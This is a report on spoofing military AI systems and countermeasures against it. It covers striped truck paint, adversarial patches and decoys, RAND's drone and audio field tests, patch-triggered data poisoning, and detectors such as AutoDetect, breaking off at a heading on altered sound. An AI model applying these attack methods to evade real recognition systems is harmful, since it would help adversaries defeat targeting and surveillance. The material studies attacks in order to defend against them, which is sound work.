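# Countermeasures against the spoofing of military AI systems

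## What spoofing, counter-AI and counter-counter-AI mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in images, steer vehicles and sort intelligence. Spoofing means giving such a system false or altered inputs while it is in use, so that it reports something untrue. Methods range from painting a truck to forging a document. Countermeasures include training the software further and having a person take a second look. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) writes on its *SABER* programme page that researchers could manipulate an AI system through its input as early as 2014. It still calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown", because nearly all testing has taken place under controlled conditions.

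Some drones over roads in Russian-held Ukraine use software to search their camera images for military vehicles. In 2026 Russian trucks began to appear in black and white stripes, apparently to evade this software, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Ukraine flies US-made Hornet drones against such traffic. The operator reportedly chooses an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it without further steering. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that a human authorises every strike. Even so, a truck that the software never flags is more likely to escape attack.

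### From image to label

The drone's software contains a model trained on a large number of images with labels such as "truck", "tank" and "nothing of interest". A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers come close to the labels. The developers don't specify what a truck looks like, so the model learns whatever colours, textures and shapes happened to separate the labels in the training images. RFE/RL names forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion as obvious candidates.

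Once in use, the model processes each new image layer by layer. Many image models are convolutional neural networks. Their early layers respond to edges, and deeper layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects, according to an essay on "hybrid counter-AI" in The Forge, an Australian defence journal. The last layer produces a confidence score for each label, usually between 0 and 1, and the system compares this score with a threshold.

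Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a plain green truck scores 0.95. If stripes lower the score to 0.6, the system reports no truck, even if it doesn't mistake the truck for something else. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* describes this effect, saying that the distorted vehicle may fall short of the confidence required for an attack. The drone's owner could lower the threshold to 0.5 to detect the striped truck again, but farm lorries and sheds would then cause more false alarms.

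Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images in the training set. A person can still easily tell what they are. Humphreys was giving his judgement of what the paint should do, and he cited no measurements of the drones' software.

### Inputs made by calculation

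If the stripes work, it is because they are unfamiliar to the model. An attacker who knows more about the model can calculate a better disguise. Training relies on computing how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. With the weights held fixed, the same mathematics gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. An image has many pixels, so slight changes that all push the score in one direction add up, even if a person would not notice them.

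An adversarial example is an input altered by calculation so that a trained model misclassifies it. If f(x) is the label the model gives to an input x, an adversarial example is an altered input x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where the size of the change δ stays within some limit ε. The limit rules out replacing the input altogether, such as swapping a photograph of a truck for one of a cow. Certified robustness gives the defender a mathematical guarantee that no change within ε alters the model's label for x.

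An opponent can rarely alter the images from someone else's camera directly, so physical attacks put a deceptive pattern on an object instead. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that makes a model misread the scene containing it. The best-known object with such a deceptive pattern is a plastic turtle made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017. A computer classified it as a rifle because of the pattern on its shell, as Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation from The Economist, recounts.

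Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the model. A black-box attack is made without it, so the attacker calculates the input on a stand-in model and relies on it to fool the target too. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), compared the two on a small image classifier that labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The white-box attack cut its accuracy to 8% and the black-box attack to 18%, so complete secrecy about the model and its training data preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The set-up favoured the attacker, since the model was simple, the pictures came from a standard academic collection and the researchers altered the pixels directly. An adaptive attack requires knowledge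 of the defence, because the attacker designs the input to defeat the defence as well as the model.

The truck's crew wants a false negative, meaning that the system misses something that is there. This is called a hiding attack. A decoy is a false object or signal meant to cause the opposite error, a false positive, in which the opponent takes it for a real target. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted the outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Zhang and colleagues point out that large numbers of false positives can also overwhelm the analysts who have to check them, until the analysts start to ignore the AI system.

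### Spoofing and its neighbours

Some spoofing gives the sensor a false signal. A transmitter can send a radar an echo of an aircraft that does not exist, or imitate a navigation satellite so that a receiver computes the wrong position. Any software that uses the false measurement, whether trained or written by hand, starts from an error. Other spoofing exploits the learned model and leaves the measurement accurate. The camera above the striped truck records the stripes correctly, but the model gives the picture the wrong label. Retraining an image model does not correct a satellite receiver's false position, and a better camera may only record an adversarial patch more sharply.

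Several other attacks on military AI often appear in the same lists as spoofing.

| Attack | What the attacker does | When it acts | Is it spoofing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False radar echo or satellite signal | Sends a signal that the sensor measures as real | In use | Yes, of the sensor |
| Adversarial patch, striped paint | Changes an object, which the sensor records correctly | In use | Yes, of the model |
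| Jamming | Drowns the real signal in noise | In use | No: the system loses an input and gains no false one |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data from which developers train the model | Before use, or at retraining | No |
| Network intrusion | Breaks into computers to steal or alter data or the model | At any time | No, though it can open the way to spoofing or poisoning |

In practice, one attack can fall under more than one row of the table. DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the example of an attacker who breaks into a store of retraining data and corrupts it, so that the model does worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. This attack combines intrusion (the break-in) with poisoning (the corrupted data), and it doesn't involve feeding false input to the system in use.

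If a system keeps learning from live data, the same input can be both spoofing and poisoning. In a 2020 essay in The Forge, Jacob Simpson proposed feeding such a system false patterns of routine activity until it classified abnormal behaviour as normal. Each false flight or signal would be a spoofed input when it arrived and poisoned training data afterwards. Civilian researchers call the spoofing of a learned model "evasion", and the US standards institute NIST lists evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy as separate classes in its taxonomy.

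### The ladder of measures

The drone's recognition model is at the lowest level. Counter-AI, the next level, covers measures meant to make an opponent's AI system fail. These include spoofing, so the stripes are counter-AI. Counter-counter-AI covers measures that protect an AI system from counter-AI. Ukraine could do this by retraining the model on pictures of striped trucks or by adding a heat-sensing camera. Further levels have no names of their own, so if the Russians responded to the retraining with a new pattern, that pattern would again be called counter-AI.

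These clumsy names are modelled on terms from electronic warfare. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026), from the Association of Old Crows, the field's professional body, defines electronic countermeasures as actions that degrade or neutralise an enemy's use of the electromagnetic spectrum, such as jamming and deception. Electronic counter-countermeasures keep one's own radars and radios working despite them, for example by having a radio hop between frequencies to escape a jammer. Zhang and colleagues draw the same comparison, with the radar contest of the Second World War in mind, and the C4ISRNET opinion article *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes the rival term "AI counter measures" (AICM).

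The comparison fits the sequence of moves better than the mechanism. An engineer can describe a radar receiver in terms of power, frequency and timing, and work out from these what a jammer must do. A trained model also depends on associations that no engineer chose and that its developers may be unable to list. The developers can therefore overlook a weakness that an opponent finds by calculation or luck.

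### Conflicting uses of "counter-AI"

Writers define counter-AI differently. For DARPA, it means the attack techniques that an AI red team (a group that attacks its own side's AI systems to find their weaknesses) uses to test American equipment. DARPA's programme excludes attacks that seize a vehicle's steering without touching its AI components. Simpson's essay also treats counter-AI as a means of attack, for use on an enemy. The Chinese concept is broader. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes the "counter-AI warfare" of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a combined attack on data, algorithms and computing power, including physical strikes on data centres.

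The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton uses "counter AI" to mean nearly the reverse. Its page *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* (Sant-Miller) presents "counter AI", also called "counter SI" there, as a defence of computer networks against hackers who use AI. *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques* (Payne, Friar and Smedley, 2024), a report from a US defence information centre, also uses the term for stopping hostile AI tools in cyberspace. *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, written by a former CIA official for The Cipher Brief, applies it to the race to protect AI systems from manipulation, which is counter-counter-AI in the terms set out above.

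From here on, this report uses "counter-AI" in a somewhat broader sense than DARPA does, to mean any attack on an opponent's AI system, by any means and for any purpose. Booz Allen's product fits this definition even though it defends a network, because it spoofs an intruder's AI agent by planting false credentials and decoy files for it to read.

### Hard cases

An inflatable tank fools people as well as software. It counts as spoofing whenever an AI system processes the image and reports a tank, but it doesn't exploit a quirk of the model, since a careful analyst might make the same mistake from the same picture. Hardening the model therefore does little to prevent the error. Checking other evidence about the object, such as heat or movement, helps more, and decoy makers know this. Defense One found a Chinese firm advertising full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. The same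 article describes a PLA night exercise in which decoy guns and simulated unit signatures drew fire from a force with AI-assisted targeting. Firing revealed that force's positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The explanation of how the ruse worked comes from the winning commander.

Laying cardboard over a real tank requires no calculation. In *AI's New Frontier*, Osborn (2021) reports a Booz Allen scientist's suggestion that a poster or a large piece of cardboard might be enough to confuse a trained recogniser. The scientist described no trial. Cardboard on the turret leaves much of the tank in view but changes how it looks, so it is spoofing, and specifically a hiding attack. Parking a tank under trees with its engine off is ordinary concealment because it only withholds evidence. The distinction is not sharp, since a large enough sheet of cardboard would also conceal the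 tank.

In the purest case, a pattern misleads only the model. The turtle is an example, since anyone who glances at it can tell what it is. But a conspicuous pattern can also work against the attacker. Business Standard notes that striped trucks may be easier for human operators to spot in open country.

Spoofing can be done without deceiving a sensor, for example with a forged report. Many militaries now use decision-support systems, software that gathers and analyses information to advise a commander or analyst. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* lists forged documents and synthetic imagery among the ways to corrupt the information these systems analyse. A forgery counts as spoofing if the software reads it while in use, and as poisoning if it is placed in a training archive.

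Traditional deception also fits the definition when software processes the false information. In War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk in Ukraine describes faking a radio call in January 2025 from a trench he was not in. Two minutes later, Russian soldiers came out to search it. He now runs a company that develops decoys, and he says that he is proposing, and has not observed, that such tricks would work on automated classifiers.

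### The four places where a defence can act

A defence can act on the input, the model, the comparison between sources, or what people and organisations do with the answer. Zhang and colleagues advise the US Department of Defense to use all four kinds: preprocessing techniques, robust models, proper data fusion, and support teams that respond quickly to threats.

Software can inspect or clean a picture before the model classifies it. It might blur fine patterns, or raise an alarm when a picture resembles nothing in the training data. The striped truck should set off such an alarm, but a harmless vehicle of a new type might too.

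Changes to the model aim to keep the label correct even when the input is false. Ed Raff, a computer scientist at Booz Allen, told Osborn in 2021 that the most effective approaches so far involved attacking one's own models and adding those attacks to the training data. Methods that give certified robustness are also in this category. The weakness, according to *GARD*, DARPA's page on an earlier research programme, is that defences tend to work only against particular attacks.

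Comparing sensors can expose spoofing because one disguise seldom fools every type. Paint that fools an ordinary camera, for example, may make little difference to a thermal one. Sensor fusion combines the reports of several sensors into one judgement. The RAND scenario used ordinary cameras, intercepted signals and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a radar on a moving platform that builds detailed images by day, by night and through cloud. A cheap drone with a single camera cannot make such comparisons.

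The last place is the human and organisational response. A person can confirm or overrule the system's answer, and the organisation can warn its units and retrain or withdraw the model. Defense One reports that PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, has urged that commanders train with deception scenarios and practise overriding bad advice from their machines. Such checks protect better against decoys than against hiding. In the scenario of Zhang and colleagues, people have time for only a small share of the intelligence feeds, and they review the software's positive detections. A reviewer could reject a turtle labelled as a rifle, but would never see the frame with the striped truck, because the software had reported nothing in it.

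## How well spoofing works outside the laboratory

Most published attacks on image models alter the pixels of a stored picture. An attacker in the field has to print or paint the pattern and get it into the camera's view, and the pattern has to work despite distance, glare and dust. Countermeasures only have to stop the attacks that still work under these conditions. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how well attacks do so in the RAND study described above, finished in August 2021. The results cover the models and attack methods of that time, and other tests support some of them and contradict others.

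### The RAND scenario

Zhang and colleagues imagined a near-future scenario in which the US military (Blue) searches for a valuable asset that its enemy (Red) wants to keep hidden. Blue's software analyses camera images, SAR images and intercepted communications. The researchers assumed that at least one sensor would pick up the asset in some form, and that a fusion system would then assess whether it was really there.

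The researchers ruled out attacks in which Red breaks into Blue's network and edits the images, because an intruder with that much access could do more damage in other ways. Red therefore has to change something physical, such as the surface of a vehicle or the signal from a radio. They also studied only hiding attacks and left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and the preference of their sponsor, the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

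Zhang and colleagues tested SAR in simulation. They added the bright returns of corner reflectors, shapes that send a radar pulse straight back, to images of military vehicles. The reflectors cut the model's score for finding and naming the vehicles from 57% to 32%, though retraining brought it back to 56%. A reflector also shows up as a bright spot, which may lead Blue to take a closer look. Red could transmit false radar signals instead, but these could also deceive a human analyst, so the researchers regarded them as a weakness of SAR itself and left them to a separate study.

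### A Jeep in the desert

For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in Kern County, California, while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same test in more technical detail. The drone recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet. The main patches were four feet square.

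The white-box attack targeted object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. The team trained three versions of one standard design, one on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on drone photographs of a Humvee in the Californian desert.

Before the flights, the researchers pasted the patches digitally into test pictures. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut detection rates to nearly zero on all three models. The figures in Hartnett and colleagues' paper show that the effect varied by model. For the larger of two patch sizes, the table gives precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the model reports. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

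| Model's training images | No patch (precision / recall) | Random pattern | Calculated patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Cars seen from aircraft | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Humvee seen from a drone | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The patch hid the cars almost completely from the model trained on aircraft photographs, but a random pattern of the same size, which only covers part of the picture, caused over a third as much loss in recall. The satellite model could hardly find anything even without a patch. The Humvee model still drew boxes around nearly as many Humvees as it did without the patch. Its precision collapsed because the patch filled the picture with false detections, so the patch acted more like a decoy than a way of hiding. The scoring allowed up to 100 boxes per picture, so an analyst might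 still have struggled to pick out the correct one.

The printed patches did much worse. Zhang and colleagues report that they disturbed the detectors at a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), where a model might detect the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that they could not identify a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The accounts are compatible if splitting the Jeep into two objects does not count as success, since the pattern was supposed to attract false detections and suppress real ones nearby. The team published no per-frame success rate for the flights.

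To find the cause, the researchers photographed the printed patches up close with a phone. The detectors again reported objects that were not there, so printing alone had not ruined the patterns. A patch pasted digitally into a desert frame also worked. That left scale and lighting as the likely causes. In a purely digital trial, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely.

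The mismatch in the flights was far larger. In the satellite images, the smaller patch covered a square 48 metres across, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of a football field to hide something from distant surveillance. Patches that large might suit a fixed site but not a truck.

These results come from a weak attack on weak models. An attacker can calculate a patch that tolerates changes in size, angle and light, but Hartnett and colleagues did this for only one patch, and only for size. They also say that they trained their models with limited resources and did not systematically explore the possible settings.

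### Printed patches on other cars

Du, Chen and colleagues had more success from greater heights in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They placed printed patches on the roofs of cars and filmed the cars from a building at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres, both above the 100 feet (about 30 metres) at which the RAND patches stopped working. The attack was again white-box.

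The researchers measured the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object. From 40 metres, the roof patches cut the average score of two cars to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, and they worked on moving cars as well as parked ones. From 60 metres the results varied more, with the score falling to 21% of normal for a blue car in the shade, 51% for a grey car in the sun and 75% for a white car in the sun. If each car normally scored 0.9 and the threshold were 0.5, the detector would usually miss the blue car (0.19) and still report the white one (0.67).

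The 100-foot limit is therefore specific to RAND's patches and models, and other attackers may do better. But Du and colleagues calculated their patches using pictures of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights as in the later test. An attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be cannot prepare in this way.

### What the 2026 papers add

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of this work on a detector of the same type. The detector's average precision was 56% on unaltered pictures. A calculated roof patch reduced it to 6%, and a random pattern of the same size to 20%. Patterned strips on the ground around the car lowered the objectness score by 86%, compared with 73% for a roof patch.

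The order was reversed in the physical test, where strips around a car lowered its score less than roof patches did. From 40 metres, the strips left the score at 43% or 75% of normal, depending on the car. Woo and Lee suggest that the effect of strips depends on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. Their physical figures are not from a second trial, since their table credits them to Du and colleagues' 2021 results. The comparison still shows that a digital test can be wrong about which attack is more dangerous, so a defender who relies on digital results alone may train against the wrong pattern.

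A printer cannot reproduce every colour a computer can generate. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the colours came out about 46% less vivid than requested. They then calculated one roof decal using only the colours their printer could produce and another using an idealised set. They tested both in a simulated city, with a camera at about 20 to 60 metres and three vehicles they had not used in calculating the decals.

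The printable colours made the attack stronger against three of six models that label an image pixel by pixel, and weaker against two of four object detectors. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Shrestha and colleagues compared every decal with an ordinary design of the same size, since any object on a roof may confuse a model. Against the four detectors, the calculated decals succeeded in 3% to 7% of cases, at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the ordinary design. Against one pixel-labelling model, the printable decal succeeded in 77% of cases and the ordinary design in 17%, even though the researchers had not used that model to calculate the decal. On a box truck, a decal could even help the defender, because the plain roof gave one model so little information that almost any object on it improved the model's outline of the truck.

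An attacker may also want the decal to look natural, so that people don't notice it. In a matched test against another pixel-labelling model, an unrestricted pattern succeeded in 4.2% of cases. The rate fell to 0.1% when the researchers limited the pattern to coarse detail and printable colours and made it resemble an ordinary cargo marking. They applied these restrictions together, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from appearance alone. A larger decal, seen from nearly overhead, succeeded in 22% of cases with the restrictions and 56% without them.

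Spoofing works less well in the field than in the laboratory partly because one pattern has to cover many situations. When Shrestha and colleagues calculated a separate printable decal for each of 24 frames, all 24 decals worked, but a single printable decal meant for every vehicle and frame worked in only 10. A laboratory attack can similarly be tailored to a stored picture, but a truck driver has to choose one pattern before knowing which pictures the enemy will take.

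The same team also put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down distances. None of the decals worked, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. The true rate could have been as high as 13.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, that upper bound corresponds to zero successes in about 21 trials. If the true rate were 12.1%, all 21 trials would fail about 7% of the time.

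### One frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a far better patch would not hide a moving vehicle for long. If a hypothetical patch worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle in one frame in 100, or once every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames a second. The researchers consider this enough for a clever algorithm to track the vehicle. They state in a note that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors.

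Successive frames show the same vehicle and patch from almost the same angle and in almost the same light, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If errors were independent, with a 1% chance of exposure in each frame, the vehicle would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of staying hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames.

Suppose the detector's success or failure lasts τ seconds before conditions change enough for a fresh draw. With a 1% chance of detection on each draw, the average time between exposures is 100τ seconds. If τ is a single frame (1/30 of a second), this gives RAND's 3.3 seconds. If τ is one second, it gives 100 seconds, and the chance of staying hidden for ten seconds rises from 5% to about 90%. In the extreme case, the result lasts for the whole flight. The patch still works in 99% of all frames, but 99 flights in 100 never reveal the vehicle and the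 remaining one reveals it throughout.

The tests on real cars suggest that errors persist. Du and colleagues found that results differed greatly between cars and between lighting conditions, both of which usually stay the same for many frames. Shrestha and colleagues calculated their statistical uncertainty by vehicle rather than by picture, because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. These studies don't give a value for τ, which probably depends on how the drone flies. Hartnett and colleagues' resizing trial suggests that a modest change in the drone's height could stop a fragile patch from working, so a drone that climbs or descends may expose a vehicle sooner than one that hovers.

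Persistent errors also help the defender. One isolated detection looks much like a false alarm, so many trackers wait for confirmation. If the tracker needs two detections in a row and the errors are independent, the average wait is 10,100 frames, or more than five and a half minutes. When errors persist, exposures are rarer but last longer, which makes them easier to confirm. A commander therefore can't use the figure of 3.3 seconds to predict how long a patched vehicle will stay hidden.

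### The audio test

For intercepted communications, Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies a speaker from a list of known voices. On recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, it was right 82% of the time. Adding calculated noise that a listener would not notice reduced this to 70%. Simpler changes often reduced accuracy more. Ordinary static lowered it to 56%, and reducing the sampling rate, the number of times per second that the sound is measured, lowered it to 32%. Only turning down the volume had less effect than the calculated noise, leaving accuracy at 75%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate reduced accuracy significantly, and people could not hear the difference.

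The comparison put the calculated attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. It worked every time against transcription software in digital tests. The team made a recording of "we plan on retreating" that sounded unchanged to a listener but that the software transcribed as "continue forward".

Sending the sound through the air was harder. When the researchers played an attacked recording into a microphone and transmitted it by radio, the added noise was enough to stop the attack. In another radio trial, static made transcription fail even on unaltered recordings, so that trial showed more about the software's limits than about the attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer black-box method that succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, and they think audio attacks might be approaching practical use. But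 most tests of such attacks took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

### Is the risk low or unknown?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calculated hiding attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They start from the premise that an enemy who cannot edit Blue's images must rely on physical changes. This premise is reasonable for a sensor that Blue controls, but they set network intrusion aside without estimating how likely it is.

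The researchers then argue that physical patterns are fragile because Red doesn't control the height or angle of Blue's camera. The Jeep flights support this, as do the low success rates against detectors in the 2026 simulation. But the cars filmed from 40 metres show that patterns can work when the attacker can predict the camera's position. The researchers add that Red needs information about Blue's model that is hard to get. Their own classifier test weakens this point, because a black-box attack did almost as well as a white-box one.

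Another part of the argument is that Blue gets many chances to find the asset, because video contains many frames and a pattern that fools a camera would not fool radar. Errors that are correlated across frames reduce the number of separate chances video offers. They don't affect the point about radar, but that point applies only to a force with a second sensor in the area.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues argue that Red has cheaper and often better ways to hide. The audio test is good evidence for this, but it doesn't make spoofing as a whole less of a threat. Losing track of a speaker harms an intelligence unit just as much when the enemy has only lowered a sampling rate. That change did the most damage in RAND's test, and a countermeasure aimed only at calculated patterns would miss it.

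DARPA holds that the battlefield risk remains largely unknown because of a lack of tests outside controlled conditions. DARPA and RAND agree that laboratory success rates are a poor measure of operational risk. RAND's claim that the risk is smaller than the literature implies is also compatible with DARPA's view, since a risk can be smaller than implied and still be of unknown size. But Zhang and colleagues also call hiding attacks "infeasible in most cases" and say they posed no significant operational risk at the time. This conflicts with DARPA's view that the evidence needed to estimate the battlefield risk is missing.

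The public tests favour DARPA's more cautious position. They cover one Jeep, a few cars and some die-cast models, and none involved an opponent trying to win. Zhang and colleagues themselves advised the Department of Defense to reproduce published attacks in simulation or physically, and warned that their assessment could change.

How well spoofing works probably also depends on the aircraft. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a real surveillance mission in which an aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, as much as 250 kilometres from its target. At that range, a pattern on a truck would be far too small to matter. A small drone searching a road from 60 metres operates in conditions much closer to those in which printed patches have worked.

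## Detecting a spoofed input

In the trial by Du and colleagues, printed roof patches lowered an object detector's confidence in some cars even from 60 metres, so a patch may work against a low-flying drone. One countermeasure is a spoof detector, software that checks each picture for signs of tampering before anyone relies on the recognition model's output. Most spoof detectors compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, as it does for the recognition model.

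### Measuring the picture itself

Many calculated patches look like dense, multicoloured noise. A detector can look for them by sliding a small window across the picture and measuring the entropy of the pixels inside it, which reflects how varied they are. If pᵢ is the share of pixels in the window with brightness i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A window of clear sky with a single brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which eight levels of brightness are equally common has 3 bits, so a detector with a threshold of 2.5 bits would flag only the second.

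Foliage and rubble can have high entropy too. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoDetect* that the defender therefore needs to know what clean pictures normally look like to set the threshold. An attacker can also choose a plainer pattern. Stripes that are half pure black and half pure white have an entropy of only 1 bit, so this detector would not flag a truck painted with them.

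An autoencoder can detect a wider range of oddities. This neural network compresses a picture into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from the code. Developers train it on clean pictures until the rebuilt versions closely match the originals. It then tends to rebuild familiar things, such as sky and roads, better than a pattern unlike anything in its training set. The detector looks for regions where the rebuilt picture differs most from the original.

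### AutoDetect and poisoned training pictures

Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO used an autoencoder in AutoDetect, a tool for military object detection. AutoDetect checks pictures for data poisoning before developers train a model on them. In the attack it is meant to stop, an opponent secretly adds a patch to some training pictures and changes their labels, so that the model learns to associate the patch with, say, "military truck". The opponent can later trigger the error by placing a printed copy of the patch in the camera's view.

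AutoDetect works on pictures of 320 by 320 pixels. It computes the average reconstruction error in every square of 25 by 25 pixels, called a slice, and fits a bell curve to the slice errors of a few clean pictures. It then flags a new picture if its largest slice error is above a chosen percentile of the curve. The team recommend the 95th percentile or higher. The percentile refers to single slices, and each picture contains more than 87,000 overlapping ones, so a threshold at the 95th percentile does not mean that 5% of clean pictures are flagged.

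Because public military data was lacking, the team assembled MilCivVeh, a collection of 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and also used two larger collections of everyday scenes, MS COCO and VOC2007. They trained the autoencoder on MS COCO alone and needed only 99 clean examples to fit the curve for the military pictures. Every test picture appeared twice, once clean and once with a digital patch 25 pixels wide in a random place.

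The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned picture gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures, 0.965 on MS COCO and 0.970 on VOC2007. An existing patch finder called PAD came close on the military pictures, with 0.902, but scored only 0.633 on MS COCO. Three methods from factory inspection did no better than guessing on MS COCO, probably because they are designed for normal pictures that all look alike.

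AutoDetect did much worse on small patches. A patch 10 pixels wide covers only 16% of a slice, so ordinary pixels dominate the average error. The table shows the detection scores on MS COCO alongside the success of the poisoning attack on a detector trained on MilCivVeh with 30% of the training pictures poisoned. The attack succeeded when the model labelled a patched picture as a military truck.

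| Patch width (pixels) | Attack success | AUROC, 25-pixel slices | AUROC, slices as wide as the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.4% | 0.503 | 0.632 |
| 15 | 19.0% | 0.527 | 0.831 |
| 20 | 17.3% | 0.802 | 0.913 |
| 25 | 22.9% | 0.965 | 0.965 |

The smallest patch had the highest success rate in this series, although Liezenga and colleagues doubt that very small patches can poison a model well enough to matter. The attack figures are hard to interpret because the poisoned models often mislabelled clean pictures as trucks at a similar or higher rate. The wrong labels in the training data may have caused most of the errors, with the patch contributing little. A developer who tested such a model on correctly labelled pictures would probably notice the errors.

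How easily AutoDetect found a patch also depended on the patch's appearance. A high-contrast chessboard was the easiest to find, and a picture of a banana on a white background was harder.

A defender could also run AutoDetect's calculation on live images to look for spoofing. But the team inserted all their patches digitally, so the score of 0.941 does not predict how well AutoDetect would find a printed patch on a truck. The team say large, representative military datasets are needed to judge both the risk of poisoning and the value of patch detection. They acknowledge that MilCivVeh falls short because it is small, comes from public sources and shows vehicles mostly from the ground, when many military uses need aerial views.

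### Comparing answers

A detector can also make a harmless change to the picture and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, if the detector shrinks each frame by 10%, the model should still recognize a truck, but a fragile patch may stop working, as Hartnett and colleagues found when they shrank one digitally. If the model finds no vehicle in the original frame but a clear one in the smaller copy, the detector raises an alarm. Zhang and colleagues recommend running models at several scales, combining their answers and sending inconsistent cases to a person, but they did not report testing this scheme.

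Each extra copy requires another run of the model, which uses time and power on a small drone. Shrinking the picture can also make the model stop detecting a distant truck that carries no patch. An attacker who expects the check can design a patch that works at several sizes.

Too much agreement can also be suspicious. TRACE, another patch detector that Liezenga and colleagues describe, relies partly on the finding that when the background varies, a poisoned picture gives more consistent detections than a clean one. This may be because a strong patch dominates the object detector's output wherever it appears. The defender therefore has to know how a given change affects a patch before deciding whether to treat agreement or disagreement as a sign of spoofing. In its developers' tests, TRACE reached an AUROC of 0.924 on MS COCO with one type of object detector and 0.846 with another.

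### Training a detector on known attacks

A defender who has examples of patches can train a second model to separate patched pictures from clean ones. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested how well such detectors handle new patches and natural image noise, the random specks and grain that cameras produce. They pasted ten published patches onto civilian pictures from ImageNet and MS COCO, for a dataset of 40,000 patched pictures and 4,000 clean ones. They used an existing image network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier to label each list "clean" or "patched".

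When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best combination was right about 99% of the time. When Kumar and Agarwal trained each detector on one patch and tested it on the other nine, the best combination averaged 80% on MS COCO and 77% on ImageNet. Guessing between equal numbers of clean and patched pictures would give 50%. Accuracy also depended on the training patch. On MS COCO, the same combination averaged 86% after training on one patch and 73% after another.

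Noise that was absent from the training data lowered the averages by another five to six percentage points, to about 74% and 71%. Adding random noise to the training pictures did not help. The classifier that did best on familiar patches was among the worst on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who chose by scores on known attacks would have picked the wrong one. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect scores can give a false sense of security.

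Noise also made the recognition models less accurate. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, labelled 61% of patched pictures correctly, but only 12% to 20% when the pictures also contained noise. Kumar and Agarwal do not report accuracy on pictures with noise but no patch, so the noise alone may account for part of the drop.

A defender could train a detector on many patches, which might help it detect new ones more reliably. But all ten patches came from one published set, and nobody had designed them to evade a detector. An enemy's patch could differ much more from the training examples.

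### Altered sound

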